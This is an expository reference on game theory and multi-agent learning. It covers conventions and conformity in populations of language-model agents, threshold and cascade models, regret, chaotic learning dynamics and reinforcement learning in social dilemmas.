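Two shops can keep prices high without an agreement, by the same arithmetic that sustains cooperation. The theorem doesn't determine whether they will collude, undercut each other or settle on something in between. Finding that cooperation is an equilibrium of a repeated game shows that it is possible. To argue that it is likely, a modeller needs other evidence, such as the agents' history or how they learn.

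### One goal and no way to agree

Agents with identical payoffs can have the same difficulty. Suppose two agents each name one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match, and both lose 50 if they don't. Matching on any letter is an equally good equilibrium, so the payoffs don't single one out. Strangers who pick at random match one time in ten and lose 35 points each on average. Picking at random is also an equilibrium, because every letter does equally well against a partner who picks at random.

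A shared history can solve the problem. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play this game in random pairs. Each copy's prompt included its own last five interactions but didn't mention that there was a population. With three of the four models tested, all 24 copies were using the same letter within about 15 rounds. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer.

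This convergence isn't very surprising, since a simple mathematical model of the game predicts it. It is more informative that some letters won more often than others, even in models whose copies showed no preference on their first move. With only the letters Q and M available, copies of Llama 3.1 started with M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. But a copy that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, whereas one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated and made M the convention more often, a bias that testing single copies on their first move would not have revealed.

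Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a coordination game from their training data and reproduced the known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that, when asked, the models assumed they faced a single opponent and described sticking with the first letter that worked as optimal. If all the copies had done that, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. The reply is convincing about the bias towards particular letters, which no textbook result would predict. It is less decisive about convergence, since a copy that has learned to match its partner already has most of what it needs to reach agreement. Lee and colleagues raise a different limitation, that the copies are otherwise alike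 and have no objectives of their own that could conflict.

The number of agents also affects which equilibrium to expect. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate far larger groups. In small groups, early luck often determined which word the group agreed on. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With one pair of words, single copies of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A forecast based on a trial with a few agents can therefore be wrong for a large deployment.

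Agents that never follow an established convention can overturn it if there are enough of them. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter and measured what share of the population it took to convert everyone else. The share ranged from 2%, a single agent out of 48, to 67%. They cite 25% from laboratory experiments with people. Conventions that were more likely to arise were harder to overturn.

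### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why a few people can greatly affect what a crowd does. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In a crowd of 100, one person might riot unprompted, another after seeing one person riot, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so only one person riots.

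The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. Both reports would make the mistake Schelling warned against, of reading people's intentions off the outcome. If $F(x)$ is the share of people whose threshold is at most $x$, and $r(t)$ is the share rioting at time $t$, then

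$$r(t+1) = F(r(t)),$$

and the riot stops growing where $F(r) = r$. In the second crowd, everybody rioting would also be an equilibrium, but the crowd can't get there from a standing start.

This sensitivity depends on people following their thresholds exactly. If any onlooker in the second crowd joins on impulse, there are two rioters, anyone with a threshold of 2 follows, and the riot spreads to all 100. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, and found that most of the unpredictability disappeared. They agree with Granovetter that a group can fail to reach the outcome its members want. In their extreme example, 100 people who would each join a single rioter do nothing because nobody will go first.

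Granovetter adapted the idea from Schelling's work on segregation. Suppose 100 households of one group live on an estate. The least tolerant will leave once one household of another group has moved in, the next once two have, and so on up to 100. The most tolerant household leaves for a new job, and a household of the other group takes its home. The least tolerant household then leaves, another newcomer replaces it, and this continues until newcomers occupy the whole estate, although the average household would have stayed until about half its neighbours were newcomers. The result depends on who leaves first. If the household with a limit of 50 had taken the new job instead, the process would have stopped at 50 newcomers, because every remaining household would have had a limit of 51 or more. The example assumes that newcomers take every empty home and that each household has a sharp limit.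 Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare showed in 2006 that segregation in Schelling's model becomes unstable if people respond gradually to a changing neighbourhood, so a modeller needs data on how people's decisions to move vary with the neighbourhood's mix of groups.

### Information cascades

People may also follow others because they treat others' choices as evidence. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published theories of this in 1992. Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Each person sees the earlier choices and has a private hint about which restaurant is better. Each hint is right two times out of three. If the first two people choose B, the third should follow them even with a hint for A, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth person then learns nothing new from the third choice, and so is in the same position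 as the third, as is everybody after that.

If A is better, the first two people both choose A with probability 4/9 and both choose B with probability 1/9. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two start afresh (assuming that anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint). One queue in five therefore ends up at the worse restaurant, although a hundred people who pooled their hints would almost never choose it. Each person who follows the queue creates an externality, because their choice doesn't reveal their own hint to the people behind them.

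In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unknown songs in separate online "worlds". When people could see the download counts, different songs became hits in different worlds. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design for 13 language models. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some worlds it could also see how many recommendations each song already had.

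In all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. Popularity moved closer to independent judgement over time in 15 of the 16 worlds of human participants, but on average it did not in the sorted worlds of language models. The comparison is rough because the people heard the songs and chose how many to try. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched human experiment could settle it.

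### Conformity in populations of language models

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied influence among agents that had even less to base their choices on. They assigned one of two opinions to each of 50 copies of a language model. At each step they picked a copy at random, showed it a shuffled list of the others' opinions and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The copies had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no information about their own current opinion. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to pizza versus pasta.

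Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that $m = 1$ means everyone supports A and $m = -1$ means everyone supports B. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh \beta(m + h) + 1\right],$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures their bias towards A. At $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent that sees an even split picks A 60% of the time, but one that sees 80% support for B picks A only 12% of the time.

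If every agent picks A with probability $P(m)$, the group's opinion moves towards $2P(m) - 1$. It comes to rest where

$$m = \tanh \beta(m + h).$$

For $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one is a tipping point. If more than about 60% of the group starts with B, the group moves to 97% support for B, even though every member leans towards A. If fewer do, nearly everyone ends up supporting A.

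A stronger bias brings the two negative solutions closer together until they merge and vanish. At that point the curve only touches the line, so its slope is 1. The slope of $\tanh \beta(m+h)$ at a solution is $\beta(1 - m^2)$, which gives $m = -\sqrt{1 - 1/\beta}$. Putting this back into the equation gives the critical bias:

$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

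For $\beta = 2$, the critical bias is $0.707 - 0.881/2 \approx 0.27$. A group with a smaller bias can get stuck in the state its members disfavour, while one with a larger bias always leaves it. At the critical value, an agent that sees an even split picks A 74% of the time, so even a fairly strong preference may not keep the group from getting stuck. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the group can't get stuck. A finite group will eventually leave the disfavoured state by chance, but the wait grows very quickly with the number of agents.

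For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the region where groups can get stuck. The share was about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To check the region's boundary, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. As the formula predicts, groups tended to stay on that side when the pair was inside the region and moved back to the favoured side when it was outside. This is good evidence that an analyst can forecast a group's behaviour in this set-up from individual agents' answers.

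They also added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. If there are $z$ stubborn supporters of B for every ordinary agent, the ordinary agents see an overall opinion of $(m - z)/(1 + z)$ instead of $m$. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the state in which nearly everybody supports A disappears when $z$ exceeds about 0.28. So in the model, 15 stubborn agents could convert a group of 50, and the group would stay converted after they left. In one run with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents permanently moved 50 ordinary ones from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The paper reports that less than 10% was enough in some cases.

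In the paper's title, "misalignment" means that a group holds the opposite position to the one it would reach from an even split. For example, a group that favours pizza but gets stuck on pasta is misaligned. The experiments show that groups can hold positions their members lean against, but not that conformity would make agents help with a crime or deceive their users. Models may have much stronger biases on such matters, which would put them outside the region where several outcomes are possible. De Marzo and colleagues also estimated $h$ from prompts that listed other agents' opinions, so it doesn't directly measure a model's answer when asked alone.

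Agreement can also come from a bias that all the copies share, with little influence between them. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes distinguishing the two by changing a neighbour's stated opinion and measuring how far the agent moves towards it. De Marzo and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve still appeared with five wordings of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500. But the wording shifted $\beta$ and $h$ enough to move some pairs across the boundary, so the percentages above apply to only one prompt.

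It is unclear whether more capable models are safer in this respect. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more closely, and they expect the problem to get worse. In an earlier study by De Marzo's group, which Öz (2026) describes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, agents chose between meaningless options. Llama 3 70B agents could reach consensus only in groups of up to about 30, while agents using the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached it in groups of 1,000. But Hashemi and colleagues found that when the options were songs, models that scored higher on a general intelligence index herded less. Their agents had lyrics to judge, and five of their models reasoned before answering, whereas De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum in models that offered it. Capable models may follow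 the majority when they have no other information, but rely more on their own judgement when they can evaluate the options themselves.

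## Checking whether agents that learn reach the predicted outcome

Finding a game's equilibrium doesn't explain how the agents would reach it. Most agents try something, see how well it works and adjust, rather than solving the game before they play it. To check a prediction, a modeller therefore writes down the agents' rule for adjusting and follows the play over many rounds.

### Regret and what it guarantees

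Suppose agents play the same one-shot game for $T$ rounds, and $a^t$ is the joint action in round $t$. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round with the best single action in hindsight, given what the others did:

$$R_i(T) = \max_{a'_i} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a'_i, a^t_{-i}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a^t).$$

A learning rule has *vanishing regret* if this number falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the other agents do. One such rule is *multiplicative weights*, in which the agent gives every action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the payoff that action would have earned and $\eta$ is a small step size. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the step size suits the number of rounds, expected regret with $k$ actions is at most $\sqrt{\ln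 k / (2T)}$. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.01.

Now let $\rho_T$ be the distribution that picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and returns the joint action from that round. The definition of regret then rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho_T}[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho_T}[u_i(a'_i, a_{-i})] - R_i(T) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } a'_i.$$

Apart from the last term, this is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. If every agent's regret vanishes, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and price-of-anarchy bounds that cover this set apply to average play. Average play may keep moving within the set.

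In the prisoner's dilemma, vanishing regret is enough to determine the outcome. Whenever A cooperates, it earns at least 1 less than it would have by defecting. If it cooperates in a share $s$ of the rounds, its regret is at least $s$, so $s$ must approach zero if regret vanishes.

But regret is calculated as if the other agent's past actions would have stayed the same, so it leaves out retaliation. Two agents that cooperate for a thousand rounds because each expects the other to retaliate if it defects earn 3 per round, and each has a regret of 2. Low regret therefore doesn't show that agents have done well.

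In other games, the set of coarse correlated equilibria is large. For rock-paper-scissors, it includes a distribution in which the players never draw. A stricter measure, *swap regret*, is what an agent could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, such as playing paper whenever it had played rock. If every agent's swap regret goes to zero, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

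Even then, average play may stay away from every Nash equilibrium. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three actions. The actions pay 0.5, −1 and 0 in the first half of the game, and −1, 1 and 0 in the second half. No single action averages more than 0 over the whole game, but a learner without swap regret adapts and averages at least 0.25. In a Nash equilibrium, agents randomise independently, so no agent can earn more than its best fixed action would pay. Hartline and colleagues prove that for any learner without swap regret, and any opponent that gradually moves away from slightly worse actions, there are games in which average play stays a fixed distance from Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers opponents that use multiplicative weights.

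### Matching pennies

In *matching pennies*, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both show heads with probability 1/2.

*Replicator dynamics* is a standard model of gradual learning, in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how much better it pays than the agent's current average. It approximates multiplicative weights when the steps are very small. If A shows heads with probability $x$ and B with probability $y$, heads pays A $2y - 1$ and tails pays $1 - 2y$. The equations are

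$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = -2y(1-y)(2x-1),$$

where the dot means the rate of change. When A shows heads often, B moves towards tails. A then follows to tails, B moves back to heads, and so on.

To see that this never ends, consider $V = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$. The rate of change of its logarithm is

$$(1-2x) \cdot 2(2y-1) - (1-2y) \cdot 2(2x-1) = 0,$$

so $V$ stays at its initial value. At the equilibrium $V$ is 1/16, and everywhere else it is smaller. Players who start anywhere else therefore never reach the equilibrium. If neither starts with a fixed choice, they go round it in a closed loop.

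Their average play is nevertheless exactly right. Dividing the first equation by $x(1-x)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{x}{1-x} = 2(2y-1).$$

After a full lap, $x$ is back where it started, so the left side adds up to zero over the lap. The right side must then average zero, so $y$ averages 1/2. By the same argument, $x$ also averages 1/2.

If the players learn by multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, their strategies spiral outwards instead, and each player shows almost only heads or almost only tails for long stretches. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that guarantees about average play can hold whether the underlying play diverges, repeats itself or is chaotic.

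### When the average is the wrong thing to predict

Suppose A is a railway's ticket inspectors and B is its fare dodgers, and both groups choose between two station entrances. The inspectors want to use the same entrance as the dodgers, and the dodgers want to avoid them. If 90% of the inspectors start at the north entrance and the dodgers are evenly split, the share of dodgers using that entrance will swing between 10% and 90%. The share of dodgers who meet an inspector will swing between 30% and 70%.

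The equilibrium figure of 50% is fine for forecasting the year's revenue from fines, but it is a poor guide to how many staff each entrance needs on a given day. The payoffs alone don't determine the size of the swings, which also depends on the starting shares. If 60% of the inspectors had started at the north entrance, the dodgers' share there would range only from 40% to 60%.

Averages are even less informative when today's actions change what is available tomorrow. With the shared resource from earlier, four users might all show restraint in 19 rounds and all grab in one. Their average rate of restraint is 95%, but the single round of grabbing empties the stock.

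### Chaos in small and large games

With more actions, play may not repeat at all. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) applied replicator dynamics to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives one player $\epsilon$ and the other $-\epsilon$. The equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time. With $\epsilon = 0$, play followed regular paths around it. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, three of the five starting points with reported measurements led to *chaos*, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, four of the five did. In the fastest case at $\epsilon = 0.25$, a small difference grew about 2.7-fold every 20 units of time. Players still earned the equilibrium payoff on average, but their payoffs varied more from step to step than at equilibrium.

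People playing this game in a laboratory also cycle, as Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) found in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2015) reports on groups of 12 people who played 100 rounds, with a tie worth 1 and a win worth 1.1, 2 or 4. The equilibrium is an even split in all three cases, but groups strayed far from it more often when a win was worth only 1.1.

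To find out whether such behaviour is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew payoffs at random for two-player games with 50 actions each. Their players keep a score $Q_j$ for each action $j$ and choose it with probability $x_j$:

$$Q_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha) Q_j + u_j, \qquad x_j = \frac{e^{\beta Q_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the action's expected payoff against the other player's current policy, $\alpha$ is how quickly players forget, and $\beta$ is how strongly they favour high scores. Play tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and players forgot quickly, and to cycle or become chaotic when the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the most complex example, an action could be very likely for a while and then drop to a probability as low as $10^{-72}$.

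A simulation that uses this rule can stabilise without reaching a Nash equilibrium. When the scores stop changing, $Q_j = u_j/\alpha$, so each action's probability is proportional to $e^{(\beta/\alpha)u_j}$. If players forget quickly, $\beta/\alpha$ is small and they choose almost at random.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to $p$ players. For unrelated payoffs, scaled to a standard size, and a very large number of actions, they calculated that play settles on a single point only if

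$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e(p-1)}.$$

The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so larger groups must forget faster or respond more weakly to settle down. Sanders and colleagues compared their theory with simulations of at most five players, so the conclusion about large groups relies on the formula.

A simpler check is to look for *best-reply cycles*, in which the players take turns switching to their best response and eventually return to where they began. Matching pennies has one. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, calculated that 97.3% of random two-player games have at least one such cycle when each player has ten actions and their payoffs have a correlation of −0.7, meaning that one player usually does badly when the other does well.

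They also simulated six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 actions. To predict how often learning would fail to settle, they used

$$F = \frac{C}{C + n_1},$$

where $C$ is the number of each player's actions that lie on best-reply cycles and $n_1$ is the number of equilibria in which nobody randomises. This accounted for more than three quarters of the variation for each rule. It isn't an exact test. Some rules found equilibria with random choice despite the cycles, and some failed to settle in games without any.

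These figures describe random payoff tables, but people design many real games. Congestion games, for example, have no best-reply cycles because they are potential games. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real games may be special, and compare this to ecology, where random food webs tend to be unstable but many real ones have lasted a long time. The percentages are a reason to check whether a complicated competitive game reaches equilibrium before assuming it does, but they don't give the probability that a particular market is chaotic.

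### Why no learning rule works everywhere

A better learning rule may not solve these problems. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no rule in a broad class, called *uncoupled* rules, can guarantee that agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, an agent's adjustment may depend on what everyone is doing and on its own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Replicator dynamics is uncoupled, as are most rules meant to describe real behaviour, since agents rarely know what others want. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to current policies. It holds even if every game considered has just one equilibrium.

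One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In equilibrium, each player chooses each of two actions with probability 1/2. Suppose player 1 instead chooses one action with probability 0.51 while the others stay at 1/2. This is the equilibrium of a slightly different game in which only player 3's payoffs have changed, so a successful rule must keep player 1 at 0.51 in that game. Under an uncoupled rule, player 1's adjustments don't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 0.51 in the original game instead of returning to 1/2. The same argument applies to the other two players. Hart and Mas-Colell show that play near the equilibrium must then move away from it in at least one direction.

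Learning rules can avoid this result by using randomness and a little memory. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) describes a rule that needs only the last two rounds. If every agent played the same action in the second round as it had in the first, and an agent's own action was a best response, that agent plays it again. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. In any game with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, agents following this rule eventually reach such an equilibrium and stay there.

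This is closer to a blind search than to learning, and it can be very slow. In the Braess experiment with three routes, all 18 drivers would have to pick the crossing route by chance twice in a row, which would take about $10^{17}$ rounds on average. Human players came close to the equilibrium within 40 rounds.

The theorem of Milionis and colleagues applies even to agents that know one another's payoffs. It covers any rule, in continuous or discrete time, that maps the current joint policy to the next one without randomness, memory or sudden jumps. The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the set of all joint policies does not, no such rule can draw every starting point onto the loop in the required sense. A similar result holds for approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching,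 for amounts up to about 0.09 when payoffs are between 0 and 1.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains how much this theorem rules out. The theorem's game depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no game has, and its definition of convergence requires a rule to treat all the equilibria on the loop alike. Without that requirement, a trivial rule succeeds in every game by choosing an equilibrium and moving everyone straight towards it, but someone has to solve the game before anyone can take the first step.

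They therefore conjecture that the real obstacle is computation, because a rule that reached equilibrium in all games, with every step quick to compute, would also give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Biggar and colleagues prove this for the move-straight-there rule. They also prove that no rule can have a quickly computable measure of progress that keeps falling until play reaches equilibrium, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different are the same. The general conjecture is open, and they show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

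Each of these theorems shows that a rule fails in some game, so they don't predict failure in the particular game a modeller is studying. For games where learners don't reach a Nash equilibrium, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, propose predicting a *sink equilibrium* instead. To find one, the analyst draws an arrow from one joint action to another whenever a single agent can make the switch without lowering its own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of joint actions that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such group is mutual defection alone. In matching pennies, it contains all four joint actions, which correctly indicates that play cycles. Computers can find these groups quickly from a payoff table, and Hakim and colleagues also estimate how likely agents are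 to end up in each one from a given range of starting points.

### Learners that do better than the equilibrium

A group can do better when its agents fail to reach the equilibrium. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 drivers on Braess's network with the link open. At equilibrium, every driver uses the link and trips take 2 hours, although 1.5 hours is possible.

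The drivers used *Q-learning*, a common method of learning by trial and error, in its simplest form. Each keeps an estimate $Q$ of the travel time on each of the three routes. It takes the route with the lowest estimate, except in 1% of rounds, when it picks one at random. After a trip that took time $c$, it updates the estimate for that route only:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(c - Q).$$

Over 100,000 rounds, average travel time repeatedly dropped from 2 hours towards the optimum and climbed back, instead of settling at 2 hours. Carissimo and colleagues attribute these cycles to drivers' out-of-date estimates. When everybody takes the crossing route, all three routes take 2 hours, so a driver loses no time by switching to another. Once enough drivers have switched, trips get shorter. The crossing route is then the fastest, but drivers on the other routes discover this only when they happen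 to try it. They gradually return to it, and trips lengthen again.

The average trip was shortest when drivers learned fast, with a learning rate $\alpha$ between about 0.6 and 0.8. When they also learned the travel times of routes they hadn't taken, and did so equally fast, the cycles could disappear. Everyone then ended up at the equilibrium, so the extra information made the average trip longer.

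This is consistent with the results on regret. A driver who always crossed would have had a faster trip whenever many others used the old routes, so these learners' regret doesn't vanish. In a group whose regret did vanish, nearly everybody would end up crossing.

The benefit is also fragile because designers have a reason to change their own drivers' learning rates. If all the other drivers have a learning rate of 0.6, a designer can shorten its own driver's trips by choosing about 0.01, which averages out the noise that the others create. In the simulations, there was no single learning rate that every designer would want to keep. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers who each look after their own driver would choose different rates and gain little or nothing over the equilibrium. A modeller should therefore predict the good cycles only if somebody, such as a company that runs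 the whole fleet, sets the same learning rate for everyone.

### Guarantees to look up and graphs to plot

The table lists the main cases in which theory guarantees where learning leads. All assume finitely many agents and actions, and a game that stays the same from round to round.

| Learning rule | Games | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing regret | All | Average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria |
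| Vanishing swap regret | All | Average joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria |
| Vanishing regret | Each agent has one action that is strictly best whatever the others do | Agents use other actions in a vanishing share of rounds |
| Vanishing regret, or best responses to the opponent's past frequencies (*fictitious play*) | Two-player zero-sum | Each player's average play approaches equilibrium, though current play may cycle |
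| Optimistic mirror descent, which responds to a forecast of the next payoffs | Two-player zero-sum | Current play approaches equilibrium |
| Better responses, one agent switching at a time | Potential games, including congestion games | Play reaches a Nash equilibrium after finitely many switches |
| Random search with two rounds of memory | Any with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises | Play reaches such an equilibrium, possibly after an enormous number of rounds |

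If the case isn't in the table, or if current play matters and the guarantee covers only averages, the modeller has to simulate the learning. These graphs help to detect cycling:

- Plot each agent's current action probabilities against time. A running average can look flat while the agents are still swinging from one action to another.
- Plot one agent's probability against another's. Convergence appears as a path into a point and a simple cycle as a closed loop. A chaotic path wanders without repeating.
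- In each round, plot the most that any agent could gain by switching alone. This is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. On the inspectors' loop, the two sides' possible gains always add up to at least 0.8.
- Plot the group's total cost in every round, and count how often it falls through its long-run average to estimate the length of a cycle. Carissimo and colleagues did this, ignoring small fluctuations, but with very slow learners their count made the cycles look much shorter than they were. The raw series showed the error.
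- Start two runs almost identically and plot the gap between them on a logarithmic scale. If it rises along a roughly straight line before levelling off, play is chaotic.
- Repeat the simulation from many starting points and let it run for a long time. Sanders and colleagues used 500 starting points for each setting, and some of their runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling down.

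## Training agents in a simulated world

The learning rules discussed so far need a payoff table, and in many situations nobody can write one. If twelve agents each choose among eight actions, there are about 69 billion possible joint actions at every step, and a single run may last a thousand steps. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, researchers instead program the world, train agents in it by trial and error, and record what the agents do.

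### How independent learners are trained

An *independent learner* trains on its own reward alone and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a form of Q-learning for this. The simulated drivers on Braess's network needed only three estimates, one per route. Here, each agent has a neural network that takes in the part of the world it can see and estimates the return from each of its eight actions. Training repeats these steps:

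1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\epsilon$ it acts at random. Over the course of training, $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.1.
2. The agent stores what it saw ($o$), what it did ($a$), the reward ($r$) and what it saw next ($o'$). New records gradually replace old ones.
3. It draws stored records at random and adjusts its estimates:

$$Q(o, a) \leftarrow Q(o, a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a') - Q(o, a)\right].$$

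The part in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

All the agents learn at the same time, so each one's learning changes the world that the others are learning about. In the stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, A gets an average of 3.6 from hunting stag while B hunts stag 90% of the time. If B learns to hunt stag only 60% of the time, A's average falls to 2.4 and A should switch to hares. But if half of A's stored records of hunting stag date from before the change, they average 3.0, which is wrong for both the old B and the new one. Once A switches, B's estimates are out of date too. Leibo and colleagues accept this problem because they want to describe what learners do, and learners outside a simulation face it as well.

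A designer can remove conflicts of interest by giving every agent the team's total reward. Huh and Mohapatra note that designers also do this when they can't work out what reward each agent should get individually. The drawback is that an agent can't tell how much its own actions contributed to the reward, which is called the *credit assignment problem*. Suppose that apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and that one of five agents cleans, one picks an apple and three wander about. All five receive the apple's reward of 1, so all five learn to repeat what they were doing. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) mention the related "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent learns to leave the work to its teammates.

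### Sequential social dilemmas

Defecting is a single action in the prisoner's dilemma, but an agent in a simulated orchard defects through a long series of moves, none of which has to be selfish on its own. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies.

The modeller first picks a behaviour to measure, such as how often an agent attacks others, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. The modeller then builds a payoff table for the trained policies by simulation, which gives four numbers: $R$ for each of two cooperators, $P$ for each of two defectors, $T$ for a defector facing a cooperator, and $S$ for that cooperator. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if, from some state of the world,

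$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

The third condition means that two agents can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The last two inequalities are called greed and fear. The prisoner's dilemma at the start of this reference has $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $T = 5$ and $S = 0$, so it meets every condition and has both greed and fear. The stag hunt has only fear.

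The result depends on the behaviour and thresholds the modeller chose. If the measured payoffs don't satisfy the inequalities, the modeller may have picked a behaviour that has little to do with the conflict of interest, or there may be no conflict.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two games. In *Gathering*, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a set time. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game after two hits, but firing itself earns no reward. The researchers classified agents that fired often as defectors.

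After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. They had no reason to fire where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them. Most settings that qualified as dilemmas had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents keep knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

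In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase their prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby earns a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defecting. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Sometimes they met before hunting, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

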